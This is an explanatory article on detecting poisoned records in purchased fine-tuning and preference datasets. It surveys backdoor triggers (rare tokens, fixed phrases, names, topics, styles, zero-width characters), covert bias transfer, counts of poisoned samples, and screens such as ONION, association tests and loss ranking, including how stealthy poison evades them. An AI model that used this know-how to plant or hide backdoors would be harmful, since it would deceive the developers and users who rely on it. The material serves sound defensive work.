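# Detecting poisoned examples in fine-tuning and preference datasets after delivery

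## What is delivered and what poison in it can look like

In fine-tuning, a developer takes a language model already trained on a very large body of general text and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions, adopts a certain tone or does a particular job well. In data poisoning, someone plants or alters training examples so that the finished model does something its developer does not want. Fine-tuning sets are inviting targets because they are small and because developers often take them from public repositories or outside vendors, as Sun, Suri and colleagues note in *PoisonForge* (2026). *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes good results from around 10,000 conversations, and a few hundred poisoned ones would be a noticeable share of a set that size.

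Developers often gather fine-tuning and preference data from contractors, and an adversary could be among those contractors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have studied the feasibility of this attack less than the poisoning of the public web.

A developer who has bought data can still inspect it before training. A screen is any procedure that scores or flags delivered examples as suspect, and what it can find depends first on what the files contain.

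### The records

Supervised fine-tuning data consist of prompts with responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce each response to its prompt. A preference pair has one prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training on pairs pushes the model toward the preferred kind of answer, either directly or through a separate reward model trained on them to score answers. The two records below are invented but have a typical format.

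| Field | Fine-tuning record | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Suggest a vegetable for a shady garden. | Why do leaves change colour in autumn? |
| Response | Lettuce copes well with partial shade. | Chosen: Chlorophyll breaks down, and yellow pigments show through. Rejected: Because autumn is cold. |
| Annotator | A-117 | R-042 |
| Batch | 14 | 3 |
| Date | 12 August 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
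| Source model | None; a person wrote the response | One named model, for both responses |

A vendor may supply all of the last four fields or none. They are worth asking for because examples from a single bad annotator or compromised source model will share a field value, even when their text shows no sign of poisoning. But a dishonest vendor can make up the values.

### Poison, backdoors and labels

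A poisoned example is a training example that someone has planted or altered to give the trained model a behaviour its developer does not want. If the behaviour appears only when the input has a feature the attacker chose, it is a backdoor, and the feature is its trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, suggest treating a trigger as a conditional pattern rather than a single string, because attacks have moved from odd tokens to long templates, themes and choice of language. Natural-language triggers, which are ordinary wording such as a name, a topic, a style or a kind of request, are the difficult case for a buyer. Some poison has no trigger. It shifts the model's behaviour generally, for example by making it refuse harmless requests, and Li and colleagues treat such shifts separately.

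Two further terms, dirty-label and clean-label poison, come from image classification. Dirty-label poison has a response that is wrong for its input, such as Lyon when the prompt asks for the capital of France. Clean-label poison has a response that looks correct. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, which applies the term to language-model data, the label is the response, and a clean-label response must make sense, be grammatical and respond to the prompt. For example, a response might recommend a particular burger chain when the prompt asks for a lunch idea. Any reviewer would pass that example, which amounts to an advertisement only together with a few hundred similar recommendations.

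The distinction is less clear than the terms suggest. The same paper counts a polite refusal of an innocent request, with a plausible reason, as clean-label, but a reviewer with strict helpfulness guidelines might well mark that response as wrong.

### From a stray token to a bias that no single record shows

Poison is easiest to see when its trigger is a rare token. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of early attacks that inserted the letters "cf". A poisoned record might pair a question about the tallest mountain in Africa, ending in a stray "cf", with an answer in Welsh. The question and the answer both look odd, so a person skimming the file could catch the record.

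A fixed phrase is harder to spot. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a test in which the words "As my personal assistant," opened every attacked prompt, including one about the area of a rectangle. People really type that phrase, so if the answer to the rectangle question ended with a line about soup, the clue would be that the phrase and soup repeatedly appeared together in the dataset. The phrase still works as a trigger despite its ordinary wording. On the open model Llama2-7B, it reached attack success rates (how often the trained model shows the attacker's behaviour in tests) of 84% and 89% for two target behaviours before any defence.

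With a named entity as the trigger, even the repetition can look innocent. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, built records in which a user called Michael asks for a kind of bird and the response is "Swallow-tailed Hawk", a real name from an 1838 book that has since dropped out of use. They mixed 600 of these with 20,000 similar records in which other users got names still current today. The open model Qwen3-8B then took on a 19th-century persona in 71.9% of its answers to unrelated questions that mentioned Michael, and rarely for other names. (The team's automatic judge of "19th-century" was lenient, as they say themselves, so the exact figure deserves some slack.)

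The trigger can also be a topic or type of request, in which case the poisoner need not add anything to the prompt. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, a request for a poem with a given title is enough to make the model include a chosen word, such as "Guatemala". Ten poisoned examples alongside 1,000 clean ones gave success rates above 70% in 11 of 12 open models, each in its most vulnerable configuration; the average over all configurations was 38.8%. The poisoned examples seem easier to spot than Sun and colleagues suggest when they call them indistinguishable from benign ones. In half of the configurations the target word appears in capitals, and in half it appears five times in one response. The clean data also came entirely from other tasks, so the ten poisoned poems were the only poems of their kind in the set. Adding hundreds of clean poems would hide the poisoned ones better but might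 also weaken their effect.

When the trigger is a style, the poisoned inputs share no word to search for. Suppose that every request written like an old-fashioned letter ("I should be most obliged if you would tell me...") gets a limerick as its answer. The wording varies between requests, and a reviewer who opens one record sees a polite request and a playful reply. Fendley and colleagues put such triggers in a separate class, where the trigger is a property of the text that many different wordings can satisfy.

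The least visible poison is a bias that shows only across many records, if at all. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to favour the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to everyday prompts. They then removed every answer in which a word filter or a judging model found a hint of the country. One of the remaining answers explains an API as "A software intermediary," which is accurate and has no apparent link to Britain. Models trained on such datasets still came to name the hidden favourite when asked for their own favourite. The success rate varied widely between models. With Ronald Reagan as the favourite, it was 96% for Qwen3-14B, 74% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 6% for Gemma-4-12B-it, against zero for the same models after clean training.

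This work builds on subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from data that have no visible connection with it. In the main experiments of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the data were lists of numbers generated by a "teacher" model with a trait such as a liking for owls. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it, in its title, to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. However, Clarke and colleagues also transmitted a trait through number lists with full fine-tuning, though in most of those runs it disappeared later in training.

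### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Researchers developed many of the available screening methods for image classifiers, whose datasets are easier to screen because each picture has one label from a short fixed list. A screener can pull out everything with a given label and look for pictures that don't resemble the rest. In the first demonstration on deep networks, which Fendley and colleagues recount, the attacker put digital stickers on stop signs and changed their training labels.

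Instruction data rarely come grouped into classes. Two thousand prompts can have two thousand different acceptable responses, and *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* notes that open-ended question answering has no ground-truth labels to check against. Some deliveries do contain parts that resemble classes, such as sentiment ratings or a split between refusals and compliant answers, and the older methods can use these as groups. For the rest of the data, the screener has to define the groups.

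The trigger is different too. A white square in the corner of a photograph is out of place, whereas thousands of real users are called Michael. Dropping every record with the name would throw away good data, and flagging the name as unusual would be a mistake in most deliveries. Users can also set off the backdoor by accident after release. Fendley and colleagues also allow for an "identity trigger", where the attacker leaves the input unchanged and alters only the response. Screening prompts alone cannot detect this kind of poisoning.

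### How many poisoned examples it takes

Until recently, most studies described an attack by its poison rate, the share of examples in the dataset that are poisoned. That suggests that a large enough dataset would make a fixed number of poisoned examples harmless. Souly and colleagues (from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities) tested this idea by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with more text for the larger models. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain string.

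One hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

The fine-tuning experiments matter more to a buyer. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless three mock-Latin words followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate. They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and a backdoor that switched the answer into German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety in 100,000 is a poison rate of 0.09%, so low that even a decent screen can flag more clean examples than poisoned ones.

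Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the Llama runs, with n for the size of the dataset and p for the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

The formula gives about 61% for 20 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 49% for 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Diluting the poison a hundredfold therefore lowers the figure by about 12 percentage points. According to the paper, other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is best read as a description of its runs.

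The "near-constant" number of poisoned examples also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. When the team raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) sixteenfold on GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. When the poisoned examples came only at the start of fine-tuning, the clean data that followed mostly removed their effect. In its summary, Anthropic limits the main finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours and leaves open whether it holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The fine-tuning trigger was also a string that no user would type, so the study gives no count for natural-language triggers.

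For subtler poison, however, some evidence suggests that the percentage of poisoned examples matters. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. Most of their datasets were poisoned throughout, as a delivery from one compromised source model might be, so they poorly represent a delivery in which a contractor slipped in a few bad records. Clarke and colleagues needed about 500 poisoned number lists among 100,000 clean ones to create a backdoor tied to the name Michael. A buyer can't treat any of these figures as a level below which a delivery is safe.

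### What the screener has to work with

The screener has the delivered examples and any metadata that came with them. They usually also have a reference set of data the developer already trusts, and a model they can train on the delivered data in a trial run to see how it responds. They don't know the trigger, the target behaviour or the poison rate, which may be zero. Any screening method that needs one of these as an input has to use a guess.

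Published tests often give the defender more information than a buyer has. Draganov and colleagues distinguish a defender who is looking for poisoning but knows neither its mechanism nor its target from one who knows both exactly. A buyer is in the first position. Results from the second still give a rough upper bound, since a tool that fails when the defender knows the mechanism and target is unlikely to do better without that information.

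The trial model comes with a trap, which Clarke and colleagues ran into with their number lists. A teacher under orders to speak German wrote 5,000 lists for users called Michael, with no German in them. Qwen3-8B trained on those lists alone never answered in German. After training on the same 5,000 together with 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists the task and the name always occur together, so training credits the trait to the task; clean lists without the name shift the credit to the name. They put this into a simple regression model, in which the share of the teacher's trait that reaches the student is

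L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one on a scale from 0 to 1, and a and c represent the model's resistance to change. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the 5,000 lists alone give about 3%, and adding the 100,000 clean ones gives about 76%. The formula is a rough sketch. It doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without clean data, and the experiments behind it used two small language models and an even smaller image classifier.

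A screener who tests a suspicious batch in the natural way, by training a trial model on that batch alone, can get a clean result even when the records create a backdoor in the real run. In these experiments, general instruction data often failed to bring out the backdoor, while closely similar clean data brought it out most strongly. The trial therefore has to include the rest of the planned training mixture, especially the developer's own trusted examples of the same task.

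## Setting a detection target and testing a screen against it

Any useful screen will miss some poisoned examples and flag some clean ones, so a developer has to decide beforehand how many of each error it can tolerate. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the screen flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

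Recall means little on its own, since a screen that flags everything has a recall of 100%. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and removed the half with the highest training loss (roughly, the examples the model predicted worst). This caught 48% of the poisoned examples, about the same as removing half the dataset at random.

Two screens with similar recall can differ widely in precision. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of several filters on natural-looking poison, most of which found nothing. Two of the settings that did find some had recalls of 39% and 40%, but their precision was 37% and 2%. A reviewer would have to check about three flagged records to find each poisoned example with the first setting, and about 50 with the second.

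### Why most flags are false alarms

If a delivery of 100,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones, a screen with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate will flag 225 of the poisoned examples and miss 25. It will also flag about 4,990 of the 99,750 clean examples. Only about 4% of the roughly 5,200 flagged examples will be poisoned.

The same calculation works for any delivery. Poisoned flags make up recall × poison rate of the dataset, and clean flags make up false-positive rate × (1 − poison rate). Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

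precision = (recall × poison rate) / (recall × poison rate + false-positive rate × (1 − poison rate))

The result is so low because the delivery has 399 clean examples for every poisoned one, while the screen is only 18 times as likely to flag a poisoned example as a clean one (90% against 5%). Dividing 399 by 18 gives about 22 clean examples flagged for every poisoned one. For half of the flagged examples to be poisoned at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.23%.

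Few screens get near that. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combine images and text, averaged 98.4% recall across 19 poisoned datasets, but its false-positive rate averaged 5.4% and reached 16.2% in the worst case. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described the same problem in intrusion detection as the base-rate fallacy, in which people see a low false-positive rate and forget how rare attacks are. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reports that most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1%, which would give a precision of 18% in the example.

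Whether low precision matters depends on what happens to the flagged examples. A developer who discards them loses 5% of the clean data, which may be acceptable. Reading them all, at a minute each, takes about 87 hours. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They still preferred to have analysts review the alarms rather than tighten the detector and miss real attacks.

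The developer also can't tell from the number of flags whether a delivery is poisoned. With no poison, the same screen would flag about 5,000 examples instead of 5,200. If the developer had estimated the 5% from 10,000 trusted examples, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points, or 400 flags in this delivery.

### What the 25 missed examples can do

The screen removed 90% of the poisoned examples, which may not be enough if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, as it did in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Their fitted formula gives an attack success rate of 86% for the 250 poisoned examples in this delivery and about 66% for the 25 that remain. With ten left, the rate falls to about 7%, and with five, to less than 1%. These figures extrapolate from one model and one artificial trigger, so the exact values are unreliable, but they suggest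 that raising recall from 90% to 96% could reduce the attack success rate more than the first 90% did.

If the attack depends on the poison's share of the dataset, as Draganov and colleagues' does, the 25 remaining poisoned examples matter less. Removing the flagged examples leaves them at 0.026% of the dataset, a tenth of the original share.

A buyer doesn't know which kind of attack to expect, so it is safer to set the target as a maximum number of missed examples, such as ten. Converting this to a recall target requires guessing how many examples are poisoned. Missing ten out of 250 means 96% recall, and missing ten out of 1,000 means 99%. The number of flagged examples the team has time to read then limits the false-positive rate. A team that can check 1,000 flagged examples and wants to catch 240 of 250 poisoned ones can accept 760 false alarms, a false-positive rate of just under 0.8%.

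### Reading a random sample

A developer could also skip the screen and read a random sample of the data. With 0.25% of records poisoned, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen records are all clean is 0.9975^1000, or about 8%. A sample of that size therefore has about a 92% chance of containing at least one poisoned example, and contains 2.5 on average.

The reader still has to recognise the poisoned examples. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance of finding any falls from 92% to 22%. Even one in ten is optimistic for answers as innocuous as those in Draganov and colleagues' pro-British dataset.

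If the reader finds no poisoned examples, the rule of three, used in medical research, gives an upper limit on the poisoning rate. When an event never occurs in n trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (The exact limit is the rate x for which (1 − x)^n = 0.05.) For 1,000 clean-looking records the limit is 0.3%, or 300 poisoned examples in the delivery, so all 250 could still be there. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thorough the search was when a report lists zero harmful events, and for poison that question probably matters more than the sample size.

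The reader would have to read about 14,000 of the 100,000 records to have a 95% chance of drawing even one of 20 poisoned examples.

Reading flagged examples is much more efficient. A random 1,000 of the 5,200 flags contains about 43 poisoned examples, and a reader who recognises one in ten of those would almost certainly find at least one. So a screen with 4% precision can still be very useful if its recall on the poison in question really is about 90%.

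### Why published scores don't carry over

Papers that introduce a screen usually report its recall, but they often measure it at much higher poison rates than a buyer should expect. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls poison rates of 5% or lower "low", although 5% is 20 times the rate in the example. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* started from 30%, "following prior settings", and settled on 20% because at 10% the attack was weak for most of its triggers. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested *GradSentry*, a screen based on gradients (the parameter changes that training on each example would produce), at 10% by default, and also at rates down to 1%.

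The table shows what this does to precision when recall stays at 90% and the false-positive rate at 5%, for a delivery of 100,000.

| Poison rate | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.25% | 225 | 4,988 | 4% |

The last row may still overstate the screen's performance, because recall and the false-positive rate can get worse as poison becomes rarer. Some screens look for clusters of similar examples, and a few poisoned ones may not form a cluster. The false-positive rate also varies with the clean data. GradSentry removed 0.06% of the examples from two unpoisoned datasets and 10.6% from another.

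Many tests also cover a narrow range of attacks. GradSentry's main experiments used four kinds of trigger, but all four led to the same behaviour, an added invitation to click a link. High recall in those experiments is weak evidence that GradSentry would detect examples that teach a model a different behaviour, such as recommending a burger chain.

A screen flags an example when its score exceeds a threshold. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) warns against choosing the threshold on the test data, since a buyer has no labelled copy of the delivery to choose it on. Of the 30 security papers it reviews, 73% relied at least partly on information that would be unavailable in practice. Those papers covered problems such as malware and network intrusion, so the percentage may not apply to data screens, but the temptation to use such information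 is the same. The best threshold can also differ between models. For GradSentry, it was around 0.70 on two models and often around 0.80 on two others.

A screen can flag the wrong end of the scale. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) applied an existing filter that flags examples with high loss. The filter was based on earlier attacks, in which poisoned examples had high loss. On two of the three datasets, nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so flagging low loss would have worked very well there.

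In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested how much good benchmark results depend on how the test backdoors were made. They studied three detectors that inspect a finished model rather than screen data. Two search for an input that would act as a trigger. The third, Meta Classifier, learns to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones using statistics of their weights. On a standard benchmark, the three detected between 69% and 81% of backdoored models.

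The team then made its own backdoored models from RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using two text-classification datasets and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, an ordinary sentence and an unusual sentence structure. By default, they poisoned 3% of the training data and stopped training once the attack worked 70% of the time. An "aggressive" version used a higher learning rate and trained for 200 passes through the data. A "conservative" version used a lower learning rate and a poison rate of 0.5%. Each version made the backdoors harder to detect than the default did in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, Meta Classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0% because aggressive training moved the weights far outside the range of the typically trained models it had learned from.

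One trigger-searching detector recognised 81% of the backdoored models in the benchmark but almost none of the team's own movie-review models, even when the team used the default recipe.

Only part of this applies to purchased data. The developer, not the vendor, chooses the learning rate and the length of training, so a poisoner can't use those settings to hide. The poisoner can choose the poison rate, but the conservative recipe changed it together with the learning rate, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one model and simple classification tasks. Their results are a good reason to distrust a benchmark score, but a buyer can't use them to correct it.

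### Seeded tests

A developer can test a screen on its own delivery by adding known poisoned examples, called seeded poison, to a copy of the delivery. The share of seeded poison that gets flagged estimates the screen's recall. The developer can estimate the false-positive rate from the reference set, if that set is similar enough to the delivery.

The seeds should include poison triggered by a name, a topic and a style, as well as a bias with no trigger, each chosen for the harm it could do in the planned product. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) offers a useful test design, although its method audits finished models. The tests varied the task under attack, the type of planted content, the way it appeared (one fixed item, a whole sentence or varying members of a category) and the number of poisoned examples (10, 30 or 50). This produced 108 poisoned models in each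 of two model families, and clean models were added to count false alarms. A data screener could use the same design with fewer combinations. It makes sense to copy the number of poisoned examples rather than the poison rate, because 50 examples were 4.8% of the paper's training data but would be 0.05% of a delivery of 100,000.

Seeds also have to resemble the delivery in everything except the poison. Otherwise, the test can overstate how well the screen detects poison. Arp and colleagues trained two malware classifiers on harmless Android apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and recall was 96% and 88%. When the malicious apps came from Google Play too, recall fell to 85% and 73%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app had been a link to the Google Play store, so the classifiers were partly detecting where an app came from.

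Seeded responses from a different language model could create the same illusion. The developer can reduce the risk by altering the vendor's own records and keeping their length, formatting and metadata. As a control, the developer can also have the model that writes the poisoned responses rewrite some clean ones without adding poison. If the screen flags those too, it is probably detecting the rewriting.

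The test copy must stay apart from the production data, because one hundred effective seeds could be enough to plant the backdoor that the developer is looking for. It is safest to store the copy elsewhere, keep a list of the seeded records and check the final training set against that list before the real run. Any trial model trained on the copy should also stay out of production. If the developer adjusts the threshold until the screen catches a set of seeds, that set can no longer serve as a test, and the final measurement needs fresh seeds.

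If the screen flags all 100 seeds of one kind, its miss rate for that kind is below about 3% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If the delivery contains 250 poisoned examples of the same kind, the screen could still miss seven. If it catches only 90 of the 100 seeds, the 95% range for its recall is roughly 82% to 95%, or 12 to 44 misses out of 250.

The calculation treats the seeds as independent draws from the kind of poison they represent, but a hundred variations on one template are closer to a single trial than to a hundred. Splitting the seeds among several kinds also weakens the result. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers the rule of three in drug safety, notes that the rule can be applied to subgroups, but each subgroup then has its own, smaller n. With ten seeds for each of ten kinds and no misses, the miss rate for any one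 kind could still be as high as 26%.

The result also doesn't extend to kinds of poison that the developer didn't seed. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that a judging model and a word-frequency screen stopped standard poisoning attacks, but both failed against the attack that the researchers had designed. A developer who had seeded only the standard attacks would have measured excellent recall and still bought the poisoned data.

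## Text statistics and training-loss outliers

The checks that take the least compute use only the text and can be run before any training. They work best on poisoned text that is repetitive or oddly worded. Ranking examples by training loss takes a little more compute because it requires a short trial run.

### Repeated records and unusual words

A near-duplicate search groups records whose prompts or responses are almost identical. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and converts its length to a score between 0 and 1. Someone who has to write 250 poisoned examples may well reuse a template, so it makes sense to read the largest groups first. Honest vendors use templates too, and a delivery of customer-service data could contain thousands of records that open with the same apology.

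Developers often delete near-duplicates as routine cleaning. Counting them first is better, because deletion leaves one copy of each repeated record in the data and removes the evidence of how often it appeared.

The next check compares how often each word occurs in the delivery and in the reference set. The ten poisoned poems in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, some of which use "Guatemala" five times, would stand out if the reference set hardly mentions the country. But a delivery about gardening will also use "mulch" far more often than the reference set does, and the screener has to sort through all such harmless words. Word counts failed to detect a covert bias like the pro-British one in Draganov and colleagues' study.

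A count of every character in the delivery can also reveal triggers that reviewers can't see. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested a trigger made of zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and reached an attack success rate of 86%. The paper also tested paraphrasing poisoned questions with three language models. Rare-token triggers disappeared from every paraphrase and zero-width characters from almost every one, but a trigger consisting of the topic of AI survived in over 99% of them. Rewriting a delivery therefore removes the triggers that were already easiest to find.

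### Perplexity and ONION

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means the model gave the tokens a typical probability of 1 in 20. Fluent, predictable prose has low perplexity, and a stray "cf" in the middle of a sentence raises it.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used this to find individual trigger words. They calculate the perplexity of a sentence, p₀, then delete word i and calculate it again, pᵢ. The word's suspicion score is

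fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

Deleting "cf" from "I really love cf this 3D movie" leaves a normal sentence, so perplexity drops sharply and "cf" gets a high score. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. It is designed mainly to remove triggers from inputs before they reach a finished model.

On movie-review sentences with rare-word triggers, ONION removed 76% of the trigger words, and 56% of the words it removed from those sentences were triggers. In one sentence it deleted both the trigger "mn" and the ordinary word "screen". Removing an ordinary word does little harm when the aim is to clean an input, but it can cause a false alarm when the aim is to flag records. ONION removed at least one word from 29% of the clean sentences and 78% of the triggered ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 records with 250 poisoned, flagging every record that loses a word would catch about 194 poisoned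 examples and raise about 28,700 false alarms.

*Cordyceps* (2026) describes a more practical version that scores each record by its largest single drop in perplexity and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of 500 clean samples, for a false-positive rate of about 5%. The clean samples should be similar in length to the delivered records because length affects the score. A long record has more words that could score high, but each word has less effect on the average.

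ONION does much worse when the trigger is fluent. *TrapVLA* (2026) tested it on 148 robot instructions containing natural-sounding triggers, and it detected four at the default threshold. A looser threshold raised detection to 57%, but ONION then also altered 95% of the clean instructions. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) had already found low recall for triggers that kept the sentence structure normal. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), ONION reduced the success rate of one attack on a news-topic task to between 26% and 50%, depending on the model, while the rate for an attack triggered by emotional style stayed at 98% or higher.

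ONION can fail to remove even rare-word triggers from training data. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) used it to clean four classification datasets in which 20% of the examples were poisoned. Attacks with rare-word triggers still succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. A likely reason is that a model can learn the backdoor from only some of the poisoned examples, whereas at test time removing a trigger is enough to protect that input. If ONION missed a quarter of the triggers in the movie-review dataset, more than 3,000 poisoned examples would remain.

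### Associations between phrases and kinds of response

A record can look ordinary and still belong to a suspicious pattern. An association test counts how often a phrase in the prompt occurs together with a certain kind of response. He and colleagues use the z-score

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the phrase, p̂ is the share of those examples with the response in question, and p is the share of the whole dataset with that response. The denominator is how much p̂ would typically vary by chance.

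Suppose the phrase "for my landlord" occurs in 60 prompts and 58 of them get a refusal, although only 5% of all responses in the delivery are refusals. At that rate, we would expect about three. The observed share is 0.967, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/60) = 0.028, and z is about 33. An ordinary accident would not produce a z that large, and a reader who opens the 60 records will probably see the problem within minutes.

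The z-score can overstate the evidence for rare phrases. If a phrase occurs three times and all three responses are refusals, z is about 7.5, but the probability of this happening by chance is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A delivery with 100,000 phrases of that frequency would contain about 12 such cases by chance. A screener can exclude phrases below a minimum count, but that makes poison spread over many different phrases harder to find.

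He and colleagues removed the examples that combined a label with a phrase whose z-score was an extreme outlier, about 18 standard deviations from the mean of all the scores. They tried three kinds of trigger (rare words, a fixed sentence and an unusual sentence structure) on each of the four datasets. When the phrases were single words, recall was at least 98.8% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 74% in the other, sentence structure on news articles. Adding a second test based on grammar raised that 74% to 93%, but about 1,500 poisoned examples stayed in the data and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

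Most of these tests used a poison rate of 20%. When He and colleagues lowered the rate to 1% for the sentence-structure trigger, the method discarded 19% and 21% of the clean data on two datasets, compared with 0.1% at a rate of 5%. Recall fell to 83% on the movie-review dataset of the two.

The method also needs labels, so with instruction data the screener must first sort the responses into categories, such as refusals, answers in another language, answers that mention a brand and strongly positive reviews. An association test can't find a behaviour outside those categories. It would have caught Clarke and colleagues' Michael records only if someone had thought of "outdated bird name" as a category. He and colleagues did not test triggers based on the prompt's writing style. Their single-word test did catch most of the sentence-structure poison, presumably because sentences with the same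 structure tend to share some common words. It might therefore also detect a style that uses certain words often.

Clean data can also produce a high score. In a clean delivery, 58 of 60 prompts that contain "ways to hurt myself" might get a refusal with an offer of support. The z-score is again about 33, but these refusals are what the developer wants. One attack in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* uses poisoned examples that refuse harmless requests about preventing self-harm or recovering from it. Legitimate and poisoned refusals would then share much of their vocabulary, and only someone who reads the requests could tell them apart.

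If the reference set contains enough examples with the phrase, the screener can narrow the search by replacing p, the overall share of refusals, with the share among those trusted examples. If 90% of the trusted prompts with "ways to hurt myself" get a refusal, the score for 58 refusals out of 60 drops from 33 to 1.7. If only 10% of the trusted prompts about recovery get one, 58 out of 60 still scores about 22.

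### Ranking examples by training loss

The loss of an example is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the tokens of the response, given the prompt. It is the logarithm of the response's perplexity. To use it as a screen, the developer trains a copy of the model briefly on the delivery, calculates the loss of every example, sorts the list and inspects the extremes. (For preference pairs, the training loss usually depends on the difference between two responses, so an outlier means something else.)

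A short training run should teach the model the common patterns in the data. Examples that contradict those patterns, as dirty-label poison often does, should then have a high loss.

In an early test of filtering by training loss, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets. They added 100 poisoned examples, which were negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled positive. After two epochs (passes through the data), removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss eliminated half of the poisoned ones.

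They then retrained the model on the remaining examples. Filtering reduced the share of negative texts about James Bond that the model misclassified as positive from 92.8% to 35.2%, and validation accuracy fell by 3.0%. The training set had about 5,000 examples, so roughly 50 of the 315 removed were poisoned, a precision of 16%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 2% in a delivery where 0.25% of the examples are poisoned.

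The result depended heavily on when Wan and colleagues measured the loss. Catching half of the poison would have required removing 22.4% of the data using a model with no fine-tuning, and 53.2% using one trained for six epochs, which is slightly worse than removing examples at random. Before fine-tuning, the model predicts most responses badly, and after enough training it has learned the poison too. A buyer doesn't know the best time to measure the loss in advance. Seeded poison can suggest a time, though the model may learn the real poison at a different speed.

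### When poisoned examples score too low

In October 2026, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reported a similar test, again after two epochs, with the opposite outcome. It also measured the perplexity of the prompts with GPT-2, a small older model. The results are in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect screen, 0.5 for coin-flipping, and 0 when every poisoned example scores below every clean one.

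| Task | Trigger | Poisoned response | Median prompt perplexity, clean and poisoned | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Option letters in parentheses | Always option A | 24.7 and 20.7 | 0.414 | 0.029 |
| Sentiment of tweets | Text about AI | Always "negative" | 233.1 and 59.0 | 0.098 | 0.000 |
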